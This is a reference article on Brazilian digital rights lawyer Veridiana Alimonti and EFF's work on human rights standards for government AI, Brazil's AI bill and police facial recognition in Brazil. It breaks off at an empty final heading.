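# Veridiana Alimonti on digital rights and AI regulation in Brazil and Latin America

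## Who Veridiana Alimonti is and the institutions they work with

Veridiana Alimonti is a Brazilian lawyer and the associate director for Latin American policy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit that defends privacy and free expression online. Alimonti writes and campaigns on how Latin American governments and technology companies treat people's data and speech. Their position is clearest in three disputes: what a government must do before it uses an algorithm to help make decisions about people's rights, how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence and facial recognition, and when a platform should be legally liable for what its users post.

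Alimonti has argued these questions as a consumer lawyer, as a member of the committee that helps steer the Brazilian internet, and on an advisory body to the telecom regulator. They now do so for EFF, a foreign organisation that works with local groups across the region. They are also an advocate. EFF describes itself as a non-profit powered by its members, and it campaigns for particular outcomes, so its papers deserve to be read like a well-prepared brief from one side of a case.

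### From consumer law to EFF

Alimonti has worked on telecommunications, media, the internet and human rights since 2009, according to EFF. By about 2010, Alimonti was a telecoms lawyer at Idec, the Brazilian Institute for Consumer Defence. Idec (2017) says it was founded in 1987, has no ties to companies or government, and is funded by members' donations and project funding from international philanthropies.

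CGI.br's *Veridiana Alimonti*, a curriculum vitae from that time, mostly describes Idec's campaigns, which gives a fair idea of the job. In 2010 Idec sued the regulator, Anatel, and internet providers that delivered slower connections than they advertised. It won a ruling that made the companies admit in their advertisements that they did not deliver the contracted speed. Idec also wanted the law to treat internet access as an essential service, with duties of continuity, affordable prices and universal coverage. It sent comments to the public consultation on a draft civil rights law for the internet, which later became the Marco Civil. Alimonti presumably helped shape the telecoms positions, but they were Idec's, and an employer's campaign is weak evidence of what its lawyer thinks.

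EFF's biography also lists work for Intervozes, a Brazilian group that campaigns for media rights.

Alimonti's most prominent early post was a civil society seat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). The committee has 21 members: nine from the federal government, four from business, four from non-profits, three from the scientific community and one internet expert. Marco Civil and its implementing decree give CGI.br a role in shaping internet policy, including guidelines on data protection and net neutrality (the rule that providers must treat all traffic alike), but it does not legislate.

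Sources give different dates for Alimonti's time on CGI.br. EFF says 2010 to 2013, while a biography in Brito Cruz and Simão's *Direitos Fundamentais e Processo Penal na Era Digital* (2023), a collection with a chapter by Alimonti, gives 2011 to 2013. The official appointment, CGI.br's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 361, de 30 de Maio de 2011* (2011), signed by three ministers, names Alimonti as one of four full third-sector members for a three-year term. This order is the better evidence for the start date, and 2010 may be the year the candidacy began. If 2013 is right, Alimonti left before the term ended. The dates matter a little for the platform case because the Marco Civil bill reached Congress in August 2011 and became law in April 2014, so Alimonti sat on the committee for much of the time that Congress was debating it.

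Alimonti also represented consumers on Anatel's users' defence committee, from 2011 to 2015 according to an older biography, Necessary and Proportionate's *Veridiana Alimonti*. Anatel set up the committee in 1999 with only its own people on it and admitted outsiders from 2008, according to a presentation hosted by Tele.Síntese (2016). The committee's role is advisory, and it gives Anatel's board opinions and proposals on the main rules of the sector, according to Anatel's *Saiba como funciona o Comitê de Defesa dos Usuários* (2021).

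Alimonti holds a first degree in law, a master's in economic law and a doctorate in human rights, all from the University of São Paulo. The master's began with a project on how Brazil regulates communications. Alimonti completed the doctorate after more than a decade of practice. GRC World Forums' conference page *Veridiana Alimonti* still described a doctoral researcher in December 2021, and by June 2023 Brito Cruz and Simão listed the doctorate as finished.

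In between, in 2017, Alimonti made a study visit to the data protection unit of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The Council is separate from the European Union, and its Convention 108 was the first binding international treaty on data protection. Alimonti is nonetheless wary of treating European law as a ready-made model for Latin America. The Council also sponsors the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and at that December 2021 conference Alimonti attacked its draft treaty on police surveillance as a "pernicious influence" on Latin American privacy law. A Brazilian or Chilean legislator may well import European police powers without the European courts and data protection authorities that restrain them.

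Alimonti started at EFF as a senior policy analyst and had become associate director by the time of that talk. EFF's staff page still listed them in that post in August 2026, two months after Nicole Ozer became its executive director. The job consists largely of coordinating EFF's work with local organisations and activists, so authorship is harder to establish than it would be for an academic. Some texts carry Alimonti's name alone, and only these are safe evidence of Alimonti's own view. Others also carry a colleague's name, and EFF issues some as an organisation. Coalitions also publish statements that dozens of groups sign, usually after bargaining over the wording.

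### How the inter-American system binds states

Much of Alimonti's argument about AI rests on the American Convention on Human Rights, which member states of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas, adopted in 1969. It protects mainly civil and political rights, including fair trial, privacy, free expression and equality before the law. Brazil joined in 1992. EFF holds Latin American governments to the convention, although its own country, the United States, signed but never ratified it.

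Under Article 1(1), a state's basic duties are to respect the listed rights, meaning that its own officials may not violate them, and to guarantee them. EFF explained in its 2024 report on government use of AI that the second duty requires a state to prevent violations, investigate and punish those that happen, and give victims a remedy and reparation. This duty also covers the conduct of private parties. Regardless of intent, the state is responsible if a contractor acting for it violates someone's rights, or if officials let a violation happen and do nothing.

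The Protocol of San Salvador, which OAS members adopted in 1988, adds economic, social and cultural rights such as health, social security and education. States may realise these rights gradually, as resources allow, but are not supposed to reduce existing protections. The Protocol is weaker than the Convention because it lets individuals bring complaints only about education and certain trade union rights. Since 2017, the Court has partly worked around this limit by deciding social rights cases under Article 26 of the Convention, a brief clause on "progressive development". Some of its judges have objected that the clause cannot support such rulings. This matters in practice for anyone who wants to challenge an algorithm that allocates welfare benefits.

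Two bodies apply these treaties. A case begins at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a Washington-based body of seven independent experts. A person who has exhausted their options in domestic courts can petition it, normally within six months of the final decision. The Commission decides whether the petition is admissible, hears both sides, and may broker a settlement. If the parties don't settle, it issues findings and recommendations. It also reports on human rights conditions in each country and has a special rapporteur for freedom of expression, whose office publishes standards on online speech.

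If the state does not follow the recommendations, the Commission can take the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has seven judges and sits in San José, Costa Rica. Individuals cannot file cases there themselves, and the Court can hear a case only if the state has accepted its jurisdiction, as Brazil did in 1998. The Court also gives advisory opinions on what the treaties mean.

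The Court's judgments are final and cannot be appealed. Under Article 68 of the Convention, states undertake to comply with them in any case to which they are parties. Besides awarding money, the Court can order a state to reopen an investigation or change a law. It has already ruled against Brazil in a surveillance case, *Escher v. Brazil* (2009). It found that police in the state of Paraná had violated the privacy of members of rural workers' organisations by tapping their telephones, and ordered compensation.

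The Court has no means of force. It asks for progress reports, holds hearings on compliance, and can report a defiant state to the OAS General Assembly. These measures often get compensation paid, but they work much less well when a judgment conflicts with something a government or a national court cares about. In *Gomes Lund v. Brazil* (2010), the Court held that Brazil's amnesty law could not block investigation of the military dictatorship's crimes. Brazil's Supreme Court had upheld the same law seven months earlier, and the Inter-American Court's judgment did not repeal it.

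EFF argues, more boldly, that a state's duties include all of the Court's case law, even rulings in cases against other states, because the Court is the Convention's "ultimate interpreter". EFF says every national judge must therefore check domestic law against that case law. Lawyers call this "conventionality control". EFF adds that officials must follow the *pro persona* principle, which means choosing the reading of the Convention that best protects the person affected.

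This doctrine comes from the Inter-American Court itself, not EFF. It goes further than the text of Article 68, which covers only cases to which the state is a party, and some national courts have resisted it. In 2017, Argentina's Supreme Court refused to revoke one of its own rulings when the Inter-American Court told it to, even though Argentina had lost the case. Much of the 2024 report's practical force depends on whether the Inter-American Court's precedents are law that already governs a ministry's software, as the doctrine holds, or persuasive material that a national judge may disregard.

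Brazil's Supreme Court held in 2008 that human rights treaties like the Convention rank below the constitution but above ordinary statutes. A Brazilian judge can therefore refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Convention, without waiting years for a ruling from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

### The Brazilian laws and who makes them

The general data protection law (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018, sets out when companies and public bodies may process personal data and what rights people have over it. One of its stated foundations is informational self-determination, a person's right to decide when and how far others may reveal and use information about them. Consent is an obvious but not very good tool for this, since few people read what they agree to. Lugati and Almeida (2020), in *Da evolução das legislações sobre proteção de dados*, argue that Brazilian law needs to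 reassess how much consent can do to secure that right. In 2022 Congress added data protection to the constitution as a separate fundamental right. But the LGPD makes a large exception for processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation, which includes police facial recognition.

The national data protection authority (ANPD) enforces the LGPD. It writes detailed rules, investigates, and can fine companies or order them to stop processing data.

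Marco Civil, the Civil Rights Framework for the Internet, is Law 12.965 of 2014. It guarantees privacy, free expression and net neutrality online and specifies which connection records providers must keep. Article 19, the main provision at issue in the platform case, covers intermediary liability, which is an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post.

New federal statutes must pass both houses of Congress, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. The house where a bill starts sends it to the other for review. If the second house amends the bill, the first makes the final decision on the amendments. The president may then sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto. Both bills discussed here began in the Senate. PL 2338/2023, the general AI bill, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber. PL 2630/2020, the platform regulation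 bill that most Brazilians know as the "Fake News Bill", stalled in the Chamber.

According to a civil society platform for the 2023 CGI.br elections, more than two hundred bills before Congress could endanger digital rights. That count depends on what campaigners consider dangerous, but it helps explain why groups like EFF spend so much effort on drafts that never become law.

### Main publications

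- June 2023: "Convenções de cibercrimes e persecução penal internacional", a chapter on cybercrime treaties and international prosecution, which Alimonti signed alone. It appears in Brito Cruz and Simão's collection, which grew out of a São Paulo congress of August 2022. The chapter before it is by a Brazilian diplomat who was vice-chair of the UN committee drafting a cybercrime convention.
- 2023: "Settled Human Rights Standards as Building Blocks for Platform Accountability and Regulation", on EFF's blog, Deeplinks, under Alimonti's name. The Chamber of Deputies put off its vote on PL 2630 the same year.
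- 2024: *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations*, the EFF report on government use of AI in the region.
- December 2024: "Brazil's Internet Intermediary Liability Rules Under Trial", also on Deeplinks under Alimonti's name. The Senate passed the AI bill that month, while the Supreme Court was hearing the challenge to Article 19 that it decided in June 2025.

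## A human rights test for government use of AI

Latin American governments use software to help decide who gets welfare, which children may be in danger and who might commit a crime. *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024) argues that most of these governments accepted rules for such decisions when they ratified the American Convention. The paper's test is drawn from the Convention, so it applies even in a country with no AI statute.

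Rafaela Cavalcanti de Alcântara worked on the report as a consultant, and EFF lawyers and technologists reviewed it, so parts of it may not be Alimonti's own view. For each right, the two authors collect what the Inter-American Court and Commission have held, then list "implications" for algorithms, which are their own inferences. Many of the judgments behind these inferences concern subjects such as massacres, child custody and bank deposits, and a government lawyer could fairly dispute some of the analogies.

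The test has a very wide scope, covering every branch and level of government and contractors acting for them. An AI/ADM (automated decision-making) system is any algorithm that a computer runs and an institution uses in making decisions, with or without machine learning. A rights-affecting determination is any prediction, recommendation, classification or decision that may affect someone's human rights. A hospital's triage model counts, and so may a language model that state schools have to use for lesson plans. A ministry therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by calling its scoring formula a spreadsheet. But fairly trivial tools also face, at least on paper, the same procedure as a system that can take away someone's income.

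The report is motivated by two worries about how governments adopt AI systems. The first is that they do so secretively and with little public participation, so outsiders cannot examine the political choices inside a model, such as what it optimises. The second is that they deploy the systems without the staff, procedures and legal safeguards that would protect people when something goes wrong. Decent evidence supports the complaint about secrecy. *Artificial Intelligence in the State* (García, 2024) drew on ten case studies for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. The researchers depended on freedom of information requests, which officials often answered late or incompletely.

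### The legal test

Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara accept that algorithms can serve human rights. But they hold that using one to decide about rights always carries at least the potential to interfere with some right, such as privacy, and that the state must therefore justify it like any other restriction. Lawyers call the method the three-part test, although it asks five questions:

1. Does the restriction have a basis in law? Article 30 of the Convention allows restrictions only under "laws", which the Court defined in 1986 as statutes that an elected legislature has passed for the general welfare. On that reading, a minister's order is not enough.
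2. Does it pursue a legitimate aim? The Court's list includes national security, public order, public health and the protection of human rights. A bare reference to "public order" will not do, because the state has to explain why the aim justifies limiting this right in this setting.
3. Is it suitable, meaning that it can actually achieve the aim?
4. Is it necessary? A measure that is merely useful or convenient fails if something less harmful would work as well.
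5. Is it proportionate, so that the benefit justifies what people lose?

The full test seems much easier to justify for software that refuses pensions than for software that only speeds up pension payments. An agency might object that the second kind restricts nobody, but the objection is not decisive because the software still processes personal data.

The burden of proof matters almost as much as the questions. The Court has held that when a restriction affects a protected group, the authority must prove that it did not discriminate. EFF extends this rule to automated decisions in general. That goes beyond the case law but is sensible, because an applicant cannot inspect the model, while the state should be able to.

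The main alternative to this approach is to have companies and agencies identify and reduce "risks". Del Campo (2025), in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, a paper for a free expression centre in Buenos Aires, grants that this puts duties on those who know the technology best, but warns that unless the risks are tied to legal definitions, both the company and its regulator get a great deal of discretion. A rights test also leaves discretion, especially over proportionality, but judges can draw on decades of cases to constrain it.

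### From defining the problem to evaluation

The final chapter, which EFF also published separately online, sets out the test as a procedure. Before buying anything, an agency asks what problem it wants to solve and what it knows about that problem. It then carries out a human rights impact assessment with outside experts and the people the system would affect. Together they ask whether an algorithm suits the task, whether this particular one is reliable, and whether it would work in the social setting where it would be used. They need the source code, anonymised training and test data, and an independent audit to answer these questions.

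If the project goes ahead, the agency defines exactly what the software does and what officials do with its output. It publishes those protocols and trains staff in basic statistics and in the tool's weaknesses. It then runs a small pilot and publishes the results so that outsiders can compare them against a control group. Once the system is in full use, an independent body oversees it, and the agency repeats the audits and impact assessments. Each review ends with the question of whether the state should keep the system.

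A state must not go ahead if:

- it lacks good information about the problem, or good data to feed the system;
- the decision depends mainly on human judgement, or on a goal that no available data can measure;
- its only reason is to cut costs;
- the vendor cannot show that the system is accurate and secure, or the system has a record of rights violations;
- officials cannot explain and justify its results;
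- it has a disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups or reproduces discrimination, as the authors believe facial recognition and predictive policing do;
- a less harmful measure would achieve the aim, or the design cannot deal with the risks to affected groups.

Most of these demands are hard to argue with. The demand for explanations is the most restrictive, because the authors reject "random or unexplainable rationales" for decisions that affect human rights. Read strictly, that excludes most large neural networks, including the language models that governments are now keen to use. The worry about randomness seems overstated for simpler tools. A fixed risk formula always gives the same score for the same data, and its usual problem is error.

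The procedure also assumes that an agency will stay committed to a project over the long term. García found that many Latin American projects had stopped after a pilot because the money ran out or the government changed, and few of those would have reached a second impact assessment.

### What the state owes the people affected

The Convention's right to a fair trial covers any public authority that determines someone's rights, including a welfare office. In *Barbani Duarte v. Uruguay* (2011), bank customers complained that their savings had gone to other institutions without their consent. Uruguay's Central Bank ruled on their claims under a special procedure, but declined to consider evidence that could have invalidated the consent. The Court held the procedure ineffective. An algorithm fails in the same way if its inputs omit the fact that would decide a person's case.

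So the agency must tell people about the proceeding before it decides, explain which factors count and let them correct the data. It must give reasons for its decision in plain language and explain how it and its supplier built and checked the system. On appeal, a human reviewer with real authority and expertise must re-examine the case and justify the conclusion. Because reviewers tend to trust machines, a habit called automation bias, the authors prescribe training and strict public criteria. That may help, but reviewers with heavy caseloads will still be tempted to approve the system's results without checking them.

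A model can discriminate without using race or sex as an input. The Court treats a neutral measure as discriminatory if it has disproportionate negative effects on vulnerable groups, so agencies must measure results separately by gender, ethnicity, age, disability and income. They must also ask whether the system reduces existing inequality, a much stricter requirement than not making it worse. EFF adds that data reflecting historical discrimination is unsuitable for training AI, which, taken literally, would rule out nearly all social data in Latin America.

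The agency must involve people before it settles on a system and show how their comments affected the plan. The authors borrow from the rules on consulting indigenous and Afro-descendant communities about projects on their land, which require early and complete information, no coercion, and serious attention to the answers. The analogy is a bit loose, because an indigenous community often has recognised leaders to consult, while a country's welfare applicants do not.

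All of this depends on people knowing that the system exists. EFF suggests a public register that lists each system's supplier, the institution in charge and the policy it serves. It also wants contracts and budgets to be open by default. Current practice falls well short of this. According to EFF, Chile stands out for its repository of public algorithms. Researchers mapped 113 government systems in Colombia in 2023. Brazil launched an AI observatory, OBIA, in 2024, but it measures AI adoption in general and lacks detailed information on the systems public bodies use.

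Vendors often answer requests for information by claiming trade secrets. The authors argue that a company's secret cannot override an applicant's right to understand a refusal. In *Palamara Iribarne v. Chile* (2005), the Court protected the right to one's intellectual works, but as the right of a human author. The UN's committee on economic and social rights says that companies' intellectual property does not have the status of a human right. Tomás Pomar of ODIA, an Argentine group that won a court case over facial recognition in Buenos Aires, told EFF that the manufacturer still refused to show its datasets.

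### The right to one's own data

On 18 October 2023, the Inter-American Court recognised informational self-determination as an autonomous right under the Convention in *Members of the "José Alvear Restrepo" Lawyers Collective v. Colombia*. Colombian intelligence agencies had spied for years on the collective's lawyers, who represent victims of human rights abuses, and compiled files on them. The authorities denied the lawyers proper access to those files.

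The Court derived the right from two existing rights, privacy and access to state-held information. Under the judgment, people can find out what data a public body has on them, where it came from and who else has received it. They can have errors corrected and unlawfully held data deleted, and they can object to processing that harms them. Where possible, they can also take a copy of their data elsewhere. Authorities may refuse access only on grounds clearly set out in law, and a judge must be able to inspect what they withhold.

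Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara conclude that people can also see and contest what a system infers about them. This is a natural step, because a wrong inference can make someone lose a benefit as easily as a wrong date of birth can. A welfare ministry also has little excuse for keeping its files closed if intelligence agencies have to open theirs, even with exceptions.

The judgment also requires public bodies to have either free and informed consent or express legal authority before they collect personal data. Consent is only valid if people can refuse without significant negative consequences, which is rarely the case with welfare, so in practice the state will need a law.

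### A student-risk system in Brazil, and Colombia's Sisbén

Brazil's AI Plan 2024-2028, which the government published in July 2024, proposes a "predict and protect" system to assess students' paths through school or university. EFF saw possible benefits in projects like this, but also risks of bias and excessive data processing. The application of the framework below is this reference's own, not Alimonti's or EFF's, and assumes that the system would score each student's risk of dropping out.

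The aim is easy to accept, since keeping children in school protects their right to education. The legal basis is less clear. The plan is a government policy document, so under the Court's 1986 definition a statute would have to authorize the scoring, either an existing education law that is precise enough or a new one.

Suitability depends on what happens after the prediction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students will drop out, and that the system flags 150 students, including 60 of those 100. The 60 gain nothing unless the school can offer them a tutor, a bus pass or money. The other 90 students are wrongly flagged, and the system misses 40 who needed help.

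Necessity is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Brazil's Pé-de-Meia programme, which began in 2024, already pays low-income secondary students to stay enrolled and does not require forecasts about individuals. Schools can also follow up on absences. The ministry would have to show that scoring finds students whom these measures miss.

As for proportionality, a score interferes fairly little with students' rights if only a school counsellor sees it, it leads to an offer of help, and the school deletes it at the end of the year. It would be far harder to defend if it reached the police or decided who got a scholarship. A model that learns from past dropouts will probably give poor and black students higher scores. This could direct help to them or lead teachers to expect them to fail, and a pilot with comparison schools is the best way to find out which. On these assumptions, the framework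 would not yet allow a national system, but it would allow a small pilot of the counsellor's version once there is a legal basis and an impact assessment that involves students and families.

Sisbén, Colombia's classification of people by poverty and vulnerability, is long past the pilot stage. According to EFF, Colombians must go through it to get access to social protection programmes. Directing scarce money to the poorest is a legitimate aim, and some kind of ranking is probably unavoidable. But Juan Diego Castañeda of Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, told EFF that people have no way to be heard about their classification and do not know how officials assign or change it. If so, Sisbén would fail the test on procedure even if its formula were perfectly accurate. It is also the more dangerous of the two systems, because a wrongly classified family can lose a benefit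 it lives on, while a wrongly flagged student might get an unwanted tutor.

### What counts as efficient

Governments have a reasonable case for automation. Costa Rica's government promises better decisions and less routine paperwork in its 2024 AI strategy, and Brazil's government promises in its plan that services will reach people proactively. Delay also harms rights, and a family that waits six months for a benefit is no better off for having a person consider its file. Clarice Tavares of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, advised on the 2024 report but still accepts that automation can speed up benefits and reduce fraud.

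EFF replied in its review of 2024 that "efficiency" has often meant budget cuts or less access to public services, and that states should judge what is efficient by whether it promotes fundamental rights. EFF made this statement as an organisation, but it fits the rule Alimonti co-wrote against adopting systems solely to save money.

This doesn't work well as a definition of efficiency, because it would exclude any system that harms rights, however much time and money the system saved. It works better as a point about whose costs a government counts. During the pandemic, Brazil's Emergency Aid programme refused some people cash because of inconsistencies in their registration data. Tavares told EFF that these applicants suffered from the lack of a human decision or any administrative process to challenge the result. A ministry that looks only at its own budget will call the programme efficient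 because it saved the cost of reviewing those cases, without counting the income the applicants lost.

Alimonti's position is weaker on the alternative to automation. Officials also make mistakes, hold prejudices and lose files. The framework rightly says that agencies should compare the software with other approaches, but a bad manual process can carry on for years without an impact assessment while its automated replacement waits for one. The framework also includes no estimate of what all the audits, consultations and oversight staff would cost. A small municipality with two IT employees may well conclude that it must either ignore the framework or not automate.

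### Gaps and uptake

Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara leave out the rights to work and education, environmental issues, the specific guarantees for migrants, and who should own and manage the data infrastructure. They discuss children's rights mainly where a decision might separate a child from their family. These gaps matter for the Brazilian proposal, which would score children on their education.

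Enforcement is weak. A ministry faces no fine for skipping EFF's impact assessment. Someone has to sue and persuade a national judge to follow the Inter-American Court's case law, or spend years taking a complaint through the Inter-American Commission. The framework also relies on independent oversight bodies, which governments can abolish. In 2024, Mexico's government moved to close INAI, the national institute for transparency and data protection, while expanding digital government.

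EFF hoped that governments would use the report to assess their systems and that affected groups would use it to defend their rights. By the end of 2024, EFF had joined training sessions for public prosecutors in Mexico and strengthened its ties with the Public Defender's Office in the state of São Paulo. García had used the report to summarise what states owe people when they adopt AI. EFF also published endorsements from five experts at organisations in the region, but four of them had advised on the report.

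This is modest, since training prosecutors doesn't mean they will win cases. No ministry, court or prosecutor appears to have publicly applied the framework to a particular system in 2025 or 2026. Its most likely user is probably a public defender challenging an automated refusal, who can find most of the relevant judgments in one place.

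## Brazil's AI bill, facial recognition and personal data

PL 2338/2023, Brazil's general AI bill, would make some of the duties in Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara's framework law, with a regulator that can punish violations. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023 from a draft by a commission of jurists. Digital rights groups mostly welcomed it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Rights in Network Coalition), a group of Brazilian organisations, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that without regulation AI systems would keep reproducing structural discrimination.

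Alimonti does not appear to have published a signed text on the bill, so their view of particular clauses can only be inferred from the 2024 report on government use of AI.

### How the Senate text works

The bill covers machine-based systems that infer from data how to produce a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. It exempts individuals' private, non-commercial use and systems that serve only national defence. The duties it imposes depend on risk, and the same technology can fall into different tiers. The news site Brasil de Fato (2024) explained that facial recognition might be low-risk when it is used to unlock a phone and high-risk when it is used to monitor a public square.

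At the top are uses with "excessive risk", which the bill prohibits. They include systems that:

- manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that harm their health, safety or rights;
- assess someone's personality or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit a crime;
- help to produce child sexual abuse material;
- let public bodies give people a general social score that unfairly decides their access to services;
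- work as autonomous weapons;
- identify people remotely and in real time by their biometrics in public spaces, apart from four exceptions that mainly serve the police.

High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. They include hiring, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, border control, and police tools that search large datasets for patterns of behaviour. They also include systems that evaluate or monitor students, so the dropout score in Brazil's AI Plan would probably count as high-risk.

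The bill gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and to non-discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara want these guarantees for every decision that affects people's rights, whatever the system's risk level. They also define a system more broadly, because the bill might not cover a fixed scoring formula, which infers nothing.

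The company or agency behind a high-risk system must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which identifies the dangers to fundamental rights and the measures taken against them. It must publish the conclusions, subject to trade secrets. The bill is weaker on the preliminary assessment that determines the risk tier. This is voluntary for most systems, so a supplier can treat its product as not high-risk until the regulator disagrees. The 2024 report's position on early assessment and trade secrets suggests that Alimonti would want stricter rules on both.

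ANPD, the data protection authority, would coordinate supervision. Existing regulators such as the central bank would oversee AI in their own sectors, and ANPD would cover the rest. In a 2025 legal opinion, the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil examined whether this "residual" role conflicts with ANPD's other task of setting general rules that the sector regulators must follow. A bank planning a lending model, for example, would want to know which regulator's interpretation prevails. Fines could reach 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million (about US$9 million) per violation. That is very little for Google or Meta, and the power to suspend a system is a more serious threat.

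The bill's provisions for a regulator also raise a constitutional problem, because only the president can propose laws that organise federal agencies and this bill came from a senator. The government drafted a separate bill to create the supervisory system, and the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, said in December 2025 that his text would incorporate it, according to Correio Braziliense (2025).

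### What senators removed before the vote

An earlier attempt to vote on the bill in the Senate committee failed, which Brasil de Fato blamed on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and on resistance from right-wing parties. On 5 December 2024 the government and the opposition reached a deal, and the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote. Brasil de Fato reported that the main dispute was over passages requiring AI systems to respect "information integrity" and combat disinformation, and that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, cut some of the text to get an agreement.

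Opposition senators, including Marcos Rogério, also had social networks' recommendation algorithms removed from the high-risk list. Under the final text, only a separate law may regulate how AI moderates and recommends online content.

The opposition's concern about "information integrity" was reasonable, because the phrase is vague and a regulator could use it to press companies into removing lawful speech. Alimonti's own framework requires restrictions on rights to have a clear basis in law, and this one would probably have failed that test. Removing the algorithms from the high-risk list is much harder to defend, because an impact assessment makes a company study how its feed affects people without requiring it to delete particular posts.

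The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December. Paula Guedes of the Rights in Network coalition told Brasil de Fato that the text guaranteed a minimum of safety. She said Congress should approve it urgently, while deputies could still add to it. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, warned companies that the text could change before it became law.

### Stuck in the Chamber

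The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The next month, Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) set up a special committee of 33 deputies to examine it. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings held by the committee between 20 May and 30 September. The committee ended the year without voting on the bill.

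Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted the committee to vote on the bill by 9 June 2026 and the full Chamber to vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate, which has the last word on amendments. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

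Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, reported that the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, and there is no sign of a vote since. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before a recess that starts on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities, according to Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. New deputies take office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, many unfinished bills are shelved at that point, but PL 2338/2023 would survive because it came from the Senate. Its special committee would be dissolved, and the new Chamber would have to decide how to continue.

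Meanwhile, deputies have been advancing narrower bills. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on the rights of AI consumers, which provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). State politicians have shown more interest in using AI for policing. A racial justice group studied 183 AI proposals from five state assemblies between 2023 and 2025 and found that they focused far more on control and surveillance than on topics such as education (Bocchini, *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância*, 2026).

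### Live facial recognition

The Senate's ban on live biometric identification in public spaces has four exceptions. The authorities may use it:

1. in a criminal investigation or trial, if a judge has authorised it, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor;
2. to find victims of crime or missing people, or when there is a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
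3. to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if they inform a judge immediately;
4. to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants and other court orders.

The use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and an official has to review the match. But the fourth exception covers most of what Brazilian police already do with the technology. To find a fugitive in a crowd, a camera has to scan everyone in it. Since there are always fugitives, a city could scan its residents every day and stay within the law. The judge who signed the arrest warrant doesn't have to have considered the cameras. The ban covers only real-time identification, so it doesn't stop police from searching recorded footage.

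The 2024 report includes facial recognition among the systems that a state must not adopt, so Alimonti would presumably reject these exceptions even if they were better drafted.

In July 2024, the Rights in Network coalition explicitly called for a ban on police facial recognition. Its members include Idec and Intervozes, two of Alimonti's former organisations, but EFF does not appear to have signed the call. EFF has separately campaigned for bans on government face recognition in the United States.

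Facial recognition is already widespread in Brazil. In 2025 CESeC, a security research centre in Rio de Janeiro, and the federal public defenders' office published a national survey based on information requests to state governments. They counted at least 376 active projects that April, with the capacity to monitor about 83 million people, or 40% of the population. Of Brazil's 27 states (counting the federal district), 23 answered and reported at least R$160 million in public spending, so the national total is probably higher. The 83 million figure is a rough upper limit, because it appears to count the people who live where a project operates, even if their town has only a few cameras at its bus station.

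The police have a reasonable case for facial recognition. Officers can't memorise thousands of faces, and many people with warrants for serious crimes live openly in large cities. At Salvador's carnival in 2019, cameras picked out a man wanted for murder even though he was in costume. São Paulo's city government credits its Smart Sampa camera network with well over a thousand arrests of wanted people. Supporters of a ban should accept that it would have left some of these people free.

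The cameras also flag many people who aren't wanted. During a four-day street festival in Feira de Santana, in the state of Bahia, in 2019, the system scanned about 1.3 million faces and raised 903 alerts. Police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. More than 96% of the alerts led to neither a warrant being served nor an arrest, although the system had flagged fewer than one face in a thousand. This happens whenever wanted people are a tiny share of a crowd. Software has improved a lot since 2019, which reduces the problem, but cities have also installed many more cameras.

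Some of these mistakes lead police to seize the wrong person. In April 2024, police in Aracaju took a young black man out of a football stadium in front of the crowd after a false match, and the governor suspended the system. CESeC and the public defenders found 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025. That is a small number compared with the number of arrests, but it includes only the cases that became known.

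The evidence on race is worrying but less conclusive than campaigners often suggest. In 2019 a research network coordinated by CESeC looked at arrests made with facial recognition and found that 90% of the people whose race was known were black. But race was known for only 42 people, and many of the arrests were in Bahia, where about four in five residents are black. Better evidence of bias comes from the US standards agency NIST, which found that year that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for black and Asian faces than for white ones.

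Arrest totals are also poor evidence of whether the cameras reduce crime. Bahia adopted them in 2018 and still has one of the highest rates of violent death in Brazil, though the rate might have been higher without them. A convincing study would compare similar districts with and without cameras, and states that have spent this much money should have commissioned one by now.

### Córtex and Argentina's AI unit

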